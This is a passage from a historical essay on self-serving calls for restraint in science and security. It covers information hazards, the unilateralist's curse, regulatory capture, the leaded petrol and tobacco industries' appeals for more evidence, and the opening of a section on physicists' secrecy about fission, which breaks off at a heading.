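# Historical appeals to responsible restraint that protected established institutions in science and security

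## How a call for restraint can protect those who make it

A call for restraint is a request that others delay, limit or give up a publication, warning, release or public debate because it could do harm. The makers of leaded petrol issued such calls in the 1920s, as did physicists on the eve of the Second World War, American officials when university researchers took up cryptography in the 1970s, and AI companies in the 2020s. Some of these calls guarded against real dangers, several protected the standing, secrets or income of the people who made them, and often the same call did both.

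Anyone who makes a call of this kind claims both that an act is dangerous and that someone other than the person about to act should decide whether it goes ahead. Evidence of the danger does not settle who should decide. A chemist may be right that a recipe would help poisoners and still be the wrong person to decide whether a rival can publish it.

Those who call for restraint are often incumbents, institutions that already hold authority, secrets or a market in the field. This is partly innocent, since the people who know most about a danger tend to work where the dangerous thing is made. But working there also gives them something to lose. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper on technology regulation, describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer.

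### Information hazards, and whose harm counts

The danger feared from a publication is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, it does not fit a company that asks a critic to keep quiet because the evidence is weak. That company is disputing whether the warning is correct, rather than arguing that a correct statement is too dangerous to print.

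Bostrom sorts information hazards in part by what spreads. It can be data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a bare idea, such as the thought that fission could power a bomb. It can also be attention, since pointing out a published but overlooked fact may save an adversary a long search. Attention hazards make a call for restraint awkward to argue in public, as a full explanation of the danger advertises it. Clumsy suppression also advertises it, because an adversary who notices the suppression may infer that the idea is valuable.

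Bostrom's list of information hazards also includes some that threaten only the holder of the information. A competitor may learn a firm's methods, a rival may obtain its intellectual property, or an institution may be embarrassed. A burglar faces an information hazard when the police might learn where he is. A warning that information is hazardous is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies who is at risk. A speaker who leaves this out can shift from "dangerous to us" to "dangerous to everyone" without lying. Bostrom remarks that policies restricting information have "often served special interests". He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who found it unsurprising that people whose power depends on access to secrets see publication as a threat to national security.

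### The unilateralist's curse

The best-known argument for taking the decision away from the individual is in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which considers steps that any one of several people can take alone, with consequences for all. One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same and had not, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The descendants of such rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

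In their model, a step has some true value to the public, which is negative if the step does harm. Each of N people estimates that value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let p be the chance that one person misjudges a harmful step as good. The chance that all N judge it correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose 5 actors can each publish something harmful, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The probability that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With 20 actors, it is 88%. This happens even though no actor is selfish, reckless or biased towards action. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to lie further above the truth as the number of estimates grows. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder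 has probably overpaid.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, people who act for the common good in such a situation should become less ready to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They can do this in three ways. They can pool their evidence and talk, or each correct their own estimate for the curse. They can also leave the decision to the group or one of its members while keeping their own opinion, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

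*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how far the curse affects people who correct for it. A careful actor notices that her choice matters only if everyone else has held back, and that their silence may be evidence against her. But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, their silence would carry no information, and she might as well trust her own judgement. The solution is to act only some of the time. With 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each person who thinks a paper is useful should publish it with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formulas, the chance that a harmful paper appears then falls from 99% to about 43%, but about 18% of useful papers never appear. A majority vote does much better on both counts.

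Bostrom and colleagues raise a harder objection to the principle themselves. They admit that if one "backtests" it against history, it is not clear that following it would have done good on balance. Most officials cleared to read the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, presumably thought that they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone actors better when things turned out well, and that the curse may have offset an older excess of deference, which has since weakened in science. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity still hold people back, so a general duty to defer worsens an existing bias against acting. It says that those who want a particular act stopped should argue from its specific harms. That demand seems fair wherever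 the harms can be described safely, but it has less force for an attention hazard.

### A reviewer with something to lose

People could defer to existing laws and institutions, though Bostrom and colleagues concede that this may mean deferring to biased procedures or agents. They show that even an absurd rule, under which the tallest person able to act decides for everyone, would lift the unilateralist's curse, provided that person is not biased towards or against action. An incumbent that calls for restraint may not meet this condition, because it may be biased against action.

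In an invented example, 100 papers are ready to publish, of which 20 would do harm and 80 would do good. Five people can each publish any of them, and each person misjudges 10% of the harmful papers and 10% of the useful ones. The decision then passes to a single reviewer of equal skill who loses by publication whatever its effect on the public, such as a firm whose product the papers criticise or an agency whose past mistakes they reveal. This reviewer approves a paper only when the public benefit looks large enough to outweigh the private loss. In this example, that cuts the share of harmful papers the reviewer lets through from 10% to 1%, and raises the share of useful papers the reviewer blocks from 10% to 50%.

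The table gives the average results. The last two columns show the public's total loss, counting each blocked useful paper as 1 unit and each published harmful paper as 2 units in one column and 20 in the other. All the numbers are invented.

| Who decides | Harmful papers published (of 20) | Useful papers blocked (of 80) | Loss if a harmful paper costs 2 | Loss if a harmful paper costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
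| Any one of five people | 8.2 | 0.0 | 16 | 164 |
| One impartial reviewer | 2.0 | 8.0 | 12 | 48 |
| Majority vote of the five | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 4 |
| One reviewer who loses by publication | 0.2 | 40.0 | 40 | 44 |

A biased reviewer leaves the public worse off than no reviewer if a harmful paper does less than about 5 times as much harm as a useful one does good. Above that ratio, the public is better off with the reviewer. The break-even ratio rises to about 24 if only 5 of the 100 papers are harmful, and falls to about 2.3 if 20 people can publish instead of five. A biased reviewer may therefore be tolerable for a weapon design that many laboratories could release, but may do more harm than good for safety tests on a consumer product, where most papers are useful and a mistaken one does limited damage.

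The real position is worse than the table suggests, for two reasons. Outsiders can see a harmful publication, but they rarely learn how much useful work the reviewer has blocked, because a paper that never appeared leaves little trace. The majority vote, which does better than every other arrangement here, also depends on the voters making independent errors. Five officials of one agency, or five scientists with the same funder, tend to make the same errors, so their vote is closer to the judgment of a single reviewer.

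Good faith does not solve the problem either when several people each hold a veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example. If five impartial reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging a useful paper, and any one of them can stop it, they will block 41% of useful papers. Before the debate on dangerous publications, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analysed how the arrangement of decision-makers in an organisation affects how often it rejects good projects and accepts bad ones.

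### Motive, effect and the truth of the warning

Social scientists study the general problem as regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they should control. Critics of regulation readily allege capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for showing it. They say anyone alleging capture should offer a model of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

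In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He argued that the commission would satisfy public demand for supervision and would in time come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected this to happen.

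The opposite mistake is to infer intentions from results. The economist George Stigler recommended this inference because a policy's announced goals may have little to do with its real ones. But nearly every rule makes somebody richer, so finding that someone gained from a rule does not show that the gain was intended.

Capture can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Carpenter and Moss distinguish regulation that keeps newcomers out of a market from "corrosive" capture, which weakens rules that cost the industry money. A self-serving call for restraint resembles the kind that keeps newcomers out, and it is probably not the most common form of industry influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles about AI. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation,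 that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The 17 policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* likewise worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided rules.

A call for restraint raises three separate questions: whether the callers meant to protect themselves, whether the restraint did protect them, and whether the harm they feared was real. Any of these can be true without the others. A laboratory may ask its rivals to pause so that it can catch up, but gain nothing because they ignore it. The protective effect can also arise without the motive. Economists illustrate this with Baptists who campaign from conviction to close liquor shops on Sundays, and bootleggers who gain the Sunday trade. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as today's Baptists. Even if that description is fair, it would not show whether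 the advocates are right about the risk.

Whether a harm is real doesn't depend on whether the people warning about it are sincere. A lock maker who begs a researcher not to publish a flaw may care only about the cost of a recall, even though burglars are ready to use the flaw the next day. Proof of that motive would justify taking the decision away from the lock maker, but it wouldn't make the lock any safer.

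### Five questions to ask of a case

Five questions, put to each of the nine cases that follow, help to keep these findings apart.

1. Who asked for restraint, and what did they stand to lose without it? Letters and minutes from the time are better evidence than a later guess at motive.

2. Could outsiders check the harm? *Security Classification of Information*, a work on American government secrecy, describes officials who claim inside knowledge and assume that anyone who shared it would agree with them. Citizens, and often Congress, cannot test that assumption while the secret holds. Sometimes a trusted outsider can examine the evidence without publishing it.

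3. Who decided, and could anyone appeal? An independent panel with published reasons differs a great deal from a firm or an agency that rules on criticism of itself.

4. Did the rule bind the asker too? A group that stops its own work along with everyone else's pays a price for its warning. One that continues in private gains a lead.

5. What followed? This covers the feared harm, the useful work that the restraint delayed, and any gain to those who had asked for it, with the caution that people tend to remember such cases because of how they ended.

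## Leaded petrol and tobacco: industry appeals to scientific caution

From the 1920s, American makers of leaded petrol responded to warnings about their product by asking for better evidence before any restrictions. Cigarette companies did the same from 1954. The companies mostly called the warnings unproven, so these were not disputes about information hazards. They asked scientists to withhold a conclusion and officials to hold off on restrictions that might follow from it. Both industries also funded much of the research they wanted others to wait for.

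### The deaths of 1924

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid compound that stops engine knock, in which fuel burns too rapidly, limiting how far the engine can compress it. Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors discovered this effect in December 1921, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. General Motors, the chemical firm DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey soon sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation. Midgley estimated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year (Kovarik, 2005, *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*).

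Scientists and health officials raised concerns about leaded petrol before it first went on sale, as the historians Rosner and Markowitz showed from government archives in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985). In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered the danger to the public. Midgley replied that the companies had thought about it seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken".

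General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust from leaded petrol on animals. It asked the bureau to issue no press or progress reports during the tests, because newspapers might print "scare headlines" before anyone knew the facts. Bureau staff also kept the word "lead" out of their letters in case one leaked. In August 1924 Ethyl, whose product was being tested, asked for the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication, and the bureau agreed.

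Despite the secrecy, Graham Edgar, a research director at General Motors, assured the American Medical Association in July 1924 that the bureau's results would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust. The bureau had not yet published anything.

In the last days of October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, which made tetraethyl lead. Another 35 of the 49 workers there suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. On the first day the company doctor told the *New York Times* that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". It is hard to see how the news could have harmed the public, and silence had already done harm. The state's labour commissioner said that nobody had told him about the danger to the workers, and an official blamed the secrecy around the experiments.

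Reporters soon found earlier deaths at a General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, where workers called the building the "House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men hallucinated insects. A local editor said DuPont suppressed news about the plant. Speakers at a federal conference in 1925 put the total deaths at 11 to 15, while Kovarik counts seven at Bayway, ten at DuPont and at least two in Dayton.

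The Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway death. It judged the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the experimenters had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let dust gather. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol.

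An unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* took the other side and cited reports of "complete safety" from health officers around the country. Readers had no way to know that its author, whom Rosner and Markowitz identified as Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, was also a paid consultant to Ethyl.

### The Surgeon General's conference

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925. On 20 May, Cumming brought the companies, public health scientists and labour representatives together in Washington. The stenographic record, the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), opens with his admission that no federal law would let him stop sales even if the fuel proved harmful; he could only investigate and advise.

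Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that would make petroleum go perhaps 50% further. He said that giving it up out of fear would be an "unheard-of blunder" and that only proof of harm should stop its use. His argument was about more than profit, because conserving oil was a serious public aim in 1925, when many people expected American supplies to run short.

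Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had spoken earlier in the day. He calculated from measurements of carbon monoxide in New York streets that a person in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours, if all the lead in the fuel left through the exhaust. Garage workers would inhale several times as much. One toxicologist had estimated that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning over time. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from that April in which Henderson predicted that the harm would develop so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the government noticed.

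Henderson had also overstated the danger. In 1924 he told reporters that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue might cause "gas poisoning and mania" among passers-by, but nobody found such a case among people exposed only to the diluted fuel. Warnings like this gave the companies' complaints of hysteria some basis.

Hamilton argued more narrowly that lead is a slow, cumulative poison and that no lead trade she knew of had ever become entirely safe, even with a conscientious employer. She thought careful managers might keep a factory safe, but she did not see how anyone could do the same for a whole country. She urged the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done during the war after a solvent used on fighter planes killed 12 workers.

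The case for waiting rested partly on the claim that lead had no substitute. Kovarik found that General Motors had studied ethyl alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916 and that alcohol blends were in routine use abroad. In September 1925 Howard wrote to a colleague that petrol blended with benzene resisted knock as well as or better than Standard's leaded fuel. Lead was cheaper, at about a penny a gallon, and Ethyl held the patents on it.

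Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician who advised Ethyl, promised Henderson in reply that the company would stop distribution at once if anyone could show an actual hazard to the public. That promise shaped the next forty years. Until someone showed such a hazard, he said, so useful a material could not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions".

Kehoe's own data were flawed. His control animals, which should not have been exposed to lead, had absorbed it from cans of concentrate stored nearby. His human controls, men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, also had lead in their excreta. Howard Haggard of Yale took this to mean that the fuel was already contaminating people. David Edsall of Harvard suspected a laboratory error or an unnoticed exposure and said the results could not count as evidence. Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, thought someone must first show that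 the exhaust was harmless.

Some scientists said less in public than they believed. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University had studied leaded petrol for Ethyl. Rosner and Markowitz report that nine days before the conference he wrote to a federal official that he was "convinced that there is some hazard", and asked him to keep the remark confidential. Others sincerely wanted proof first. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the health statistics of large cities would justify a ban.

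Delegates spent the last hour of the conference debating who would control the pause. Matthias Nicoll, New York State's health commissioner, moved that a committee investigate and that sales stop until it reported. Howard said his side might agree with stopping as a policy but would "object most strenuously to this conference taking such action". A colleague from Ethyl added that it would be unfair to force the company to do what it would do voluntarily. The delegates gave way and endorsed the company's own decision to suspend sales, calling it "wise". They also resolved that only public money should pay for the study and that its results should go back to a public conference that included labour representatives.

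Ethyl stopped selling, and leaded petrol did not return until June 1926. The request to wait cost the company money, whereas most later campaigns of this kind cost their sponsors nothing. But the pause was voluntary, so the company could also end it.

### What the committee found in 1926

The committee had seven scientists, including Edsall. In the autumn of 1925 its investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, where leaded petrol had been on sale longest. One doctor took each man's work history and assigned him a random number, so that the other examiners did not know who had worked with leaded fuel. They looked for symptoms, for lead in the faeces, and for the speckled red blood cells that lead can cause.

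The table shows what share of each of the five groups excreted more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, according to the report of the Surgeon General's committee (1926).

| Group | Men | Share above 0.3 mg of lead per gram |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, unleaded petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
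| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 83% |

The drivers who used leaded petrol were no worse off than the other drivers. The garage workers who handled it had stored somewhat more lead than those who did not, but none had recognisable lead poisoning. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that regulations controlled its sale and use.

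This was a careful study for 1925, with better blinding than much of the later work, but it was small and short. It covered only adult men, 134 of whom had used or handled the leaded fuel for about two years. If one in 100 exposed men had developed poisoning in that time, a sample of 134 would still have contained no cases about a quarter of the time. Such a sample also could not show the effects on children or the effects of decades of exposure.

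The committee wrote that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead led to poisoning or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it, but that never happened. Kehoe wrote in 1928 that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies under the supervision of the Public Health Service. He then carried out the studies himself for Ethyl.

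Rosner and Markowitz partly blame the scientists because they agreed to a quick answer, which guaranteed that a vital industry would face no disruption. That seems harsh on people who spelled out the limits of their work. The greater failure came afterwards, when the public and many officials took an interim finding as proof of safety and the government left the follow-up to the seller.

### Kehoe's rule and the price of waiting

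The historian Alan Loeb gave the name "Kehoe rule" to Kehoe's position that a product may stay on the market until someone demonstrates actual harm. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, draws on Loeb to explain why the rule suited Ethyl whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. If it was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, proof would take many years, during which the public would suffer the harm and the company would keep the income.

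The rule would favour a seller even if impartial scientists did all the research, but it favours him much more when he pays for the research himself. On Midgley's estimate of $36 million a year, a study that brought forward proof of harm by one year would have cost Ethyl's owners that much in lost income, on top of the price of the study. This gave them a reason not to look for the slow and scattered effects that had worried the 1926 committee, and not looking could delay proof without any falsification.

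For about forty years, hardly anyone besides Kehoe studied the safety of lead exposure. The lead industry built and equipped his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. In a letter to the university's president, Kehoe boasted that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead for workers and the public.

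Kehoe concluded from his research that people had always absorbed some lead, that the body excreted about as much as it took in, that amounts below a threshold did no harm, and that the public was far below that threshold. He set it at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. In 1925 Edsall had interpreted the lead in Kehoe's control subjects as a mistake, but Kehoe treated it as evidence that lead was normal. He had some independent support, because the 1926 committee had found small amounts of lead in ten government laboratory workers with no known exposure, but nobody had established where that lead came from.

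Defenders of lead also had a fair point about the opposite rule, that industry must prove a product safe. In 1975 J. F. Cole argued that supporters of this rule never define "proof", since nobody can be certain that any substance has no ill effects. A demand for perfect safety could stop almost any product, but a government can instead require specific tests before a product spreads, choose who runs them, and tighten the requirement as more people are exposed. The delegates of 1925 asked for roughly this when they insisted on public funding and a public report.

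### Patterson, Needleman and the end of leaded petrol

The challenge came from outside medicine, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1956 he had calculated the age of the Earth at about 4.5 billion years, a figure still accepted today, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead*. His method depended on measuring tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from clothing, air, water and hair kept contaminating his samples. He had to build an unusually clean laboratory before he could take the measurements.

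In a 1965 article in *Archives of Environmental Health*, Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. He estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Before industry, the air held perhaps 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. By the 1960s, city air held more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much. A control group drawn from such a population could not show how much lead an unexposed person would carry.

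Patterson had removed the main reason for assuming that these levels were harmless. He was convinced that they made people ill, although he had not shown it.

Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but advised the journal to print it so that other scientists could demolish it. This was better scientific conduct than suppression, but it backfired on him. In 1966 both men testified before a Senate subcommittee. Patterson said that health agencies violated their duties when they let industry help decide whether the public was in danger. According to Kovarik, Patterson lost his research funding over this and almost lost his post, after board members from the oil industry urged his dean to dismiss him. He found other support, and his work on polar ice and ocean sediments confirmed that lead levels had risen steeply since the industrial revolution.

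Researchers still had to find out whether ordinary exposure to lead harmed people. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who studied children, saw that blood tests were a poor guide to a child's past exposure, because lead leaves the blood within weeks but stays in teeth for years. His group collected milk teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, then gave detailed tests to 58 children with high lead in their teeth and 100 with low lead. None of these children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The group published its main results in 1979.

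The high-lead children scored about four and a half points lower on an intelligence test and did worse on tests of attention and language. None of the 39 other factors that Needleman's group examined, such as the parents' education, explained the differences. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children, and the share with problems such as distractibility rose with each higher level of lead in the teeth. An observational study can always miss a factor, but a graded effect like this is unlikely to be accidental, and researchers in other countries found similar results.

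Needleman then had to defend his honesty as well as his results. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, and an advisory council to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed the charge. In 1991 he faced a misconduct inquiry through the National Institutes of Health. Kovarik traces the suggestion for this inquiry to a law firm that represented Ethyl. The inquiry also cleared Needleman. Criticism of his statistics was legitimate, and he had to answer it, but a charge of fraud can take years of a scientist's time even when it fails. Needleman worried most about what such a charge would teach younger researchers.

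By then regulators had already begun to restrict lead. New cars from 1975 needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean their exhaust. In 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all petrol. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009), written by participants in that work, credits Needleman among others. Ethyl sued and at first won, but in 1976 the full federal appeals court in Washington reversed the decision, ending Kehoe's rule for fuel additives. The court held that Congress had meant the law to be precautionary, so the EPA did not need proof of actual harm.

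American petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead a gallon in 1973, and by 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. Average blood lead in children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Food makers were phasing out lead solder in cans over the same period, so petrol does not account for the whole decline, but blood lead also fell in other countries as they removed lead from petrol. Nriagu estimated that American vehicles burned more than six million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985.

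### The Frank Statement and the tobacco council

The cigarette companies took a similar position, though they had much less scientific uncertainty to cite. Surgeons had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and large studies comparing patients confirmed the link in 1950. Late in 1953 researchers reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the skin of mice caused tumours. In mid-December the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

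*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) describes how Hill persuaded the tobacco companies that they would do better to sponsor science than to attack it, and in particular to support scientists who doubted the link with disease. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that the authorities did not agree on the cause. They promised to pay for research and to put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge.

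The new body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known geneticist, and many of the committee's grants went to good scientists who did honest work. Much of that work concerned the basic biology of cancer or causes of disease other than smoking, so it could be excellent without helping to settle whether cigarettes killed people. Whenever someone proposed a warning label or a restriction, the companies could point to the research in progress and say the question was still open.

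Internal tobacco industry papers, later released through lawsuits and leaks, show that some of the industry's own people saw the matter differently. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the literature for the company and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British industry scientists toured American laboratories, including those of the tobacco companies, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer.

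In a 1969 memo, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" and called doubt the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described a "holding strategy" that the industry had used for nearly twenty years. It cast doubt on the health charge "without actually denying it" and encouraged scientific research as the only way to settle the matter. Panzer was unhappy with the strategy and thought it was wearing out.

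Companies used voluntary restraint in a similar way. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025), a 1989 planning document for a large British-based company shows that tobacco firms knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work. They promoted the codes to avoid binding rules and improve their access to governments. Ethyl's insistence in 1925 that its pause be voluntary left it with the same freedom from binding rules, but does not prove the same intention. The histories by Rosner and Markowitz and by Kovarik contain no comparable memo from Ethyl.

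The federal government sued the tobacco industry under civil racketeering law in 1999. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, is the fullest official account of the papers. The companies argued that they had made the 1954 pledges sincerely and had kept them for decades. Judge Gladys Kessler rejected that argument. She found that from at least 1953 the companies had publicly denied harms they knew of, and that they had used the research council for public relations and to defend against lawsuits. Lawyers had chosen some of the council's "special projects" to produce helpful witnesses. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

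The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* (2006) reported that Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and British American Tobacco were among the companies found liable, but Liggett, the smallest defendant, was not. The judge ordered the companies to keep their internal documents public for 15 years and disbanded several trade and research associations, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. The documents show what the companies intended, which Carpenter and Moss said critics of industry too often guess at. Historians have unusually good evidence of intent for tobacco. For lead, they have contracts, private letters and a pattern of funding, but nothing as plain as the 1969 memo.

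### Manufactured doubt

Scholars now use the term manufactured doubt for deliberately creating uncertainty about a finding to delay action on it. The historian Robert Proctor wrote about the tobacco industry's use of it in *Cancer Wars* (1995) and helped found agnotology, his term for the study of how people create and maintain ignorance. The epidemiologist David Michaels, who later ran the US workplace safety agency, took the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) from the 1969 memo and documented the use of the same method for asbestos, chromium and other industrial hazards. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that a few prominent physicists who had worked with the tobacco industry or its allies also disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

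Money may not have been the only motive of the physicists Oreskes and Conway describe. Several were committed anti-communists who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism, and they may have believed what they said. The people running a campaign can use sincere doubters as well as paid ones, and may prefer sincere ones because they are more convincing.

Recent work has traced the history back before tobacco. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (2015) established from internal papers that the sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) argues that sugar companies invented many of the methods usually credited to tobacco companies. Hockett's move makes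 a transfer of methods plausible, although a document describing the transfer would be stronger evidence. Sugar companies were not the first to use such methods either, since by August 1924 Ethyl had paid for research at a government laboratory, kept its progress out of the newspapers and won a veto over the results.

### Honest doubters

R. A. Fisher, who had founded much of modern statistics, was the best-known scientist to doubt that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1957 and 1958 he argued that the studies showed only a correlation. He suggested that a gene might incline some people both to smoke and to develop cancer, and pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. But he had insisted on the difference between experiments and observation throughout his career, and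 most people who have studied the episode think he was sincere.

His hypothesis had the merit that other scientists could test it. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute and elsewhere worked out what it would require. Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that a gene raises the risk of lung cancer from r₀ to r₁. Let a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene. The ratio of the two groups' cancer rates is then

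[p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀] / [p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀]

and however dangerous the gene is, this ratio can never exceed p₁/p₀. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among them. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, 90% of smokers would have to. If more than about 11% of non-smokers carried it, the explanation would be impossible. Genes do affect whether people smoke, as Fisher suspected, but nobody has found one with anything like that pattern.

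Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic raised another good objection, which was that the early studies compared hospital patients, and differences in who gets admitted to hospital can produce false correlations. Researchers responded by following large groups of healthy people, including about 40,000 British doctors, and recording who died. The objections led to better evidence, and by the mid-1960s few scientists without ties to the industry remained unconvinced.

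Fisher differed from the campaigns most clearly in making an argument that evidence could settle. He named a cause that others could look for, and Cornfield could say how common it would have to be. Kehoe promised in 1925 that Ethyl would stop if anyone showed a hazard, but he never said how many cases, in whom, or over how many years would count as showing it. The tobacco companies likewise set no result that would make them withdraw a cigarette, and judging by their own files, some of the people asking for more research already believed the answer. Money and sincerity separate Fisher from the campaigns less cleanly, because he took industry fees, and Kehoe, who advised a journal to print his strongest critic, may well have believed in his threshold to the end.

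It also matters who bears the risk while research continues. A scientist who asks a colleague to repeat an experiment before publishing only delays a paper, but when a company asks for the same delay and keeps selling its product, its customers and bystanders are exposed to possible harm. The size of that risk should affect how much proof anyone can reasonably demand. Smokers bought the cigarettes themselves, though many were already addicted and the companies denied the danger, while the children whose teeth Needleman collected had not chosen to breathe exhaust.

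## Physicists' silence on nuclear fission, 1939–1942

In early 1939 a handful of physicists, most of them refugees from fascism, asked their colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Unlike the lead and tobacco companies, which disputed the findings against them, these physicists feared that the findings were true and that German scientists would use them to build a bomb. The findings were therefore an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. The physicists had no institution behind them. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian who led the effort, had a three-month guest appointment at Columbia University in New York and paid for his research with borrowed money, according to OSTI, the US energy department's information office.

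### Szilard's appeal

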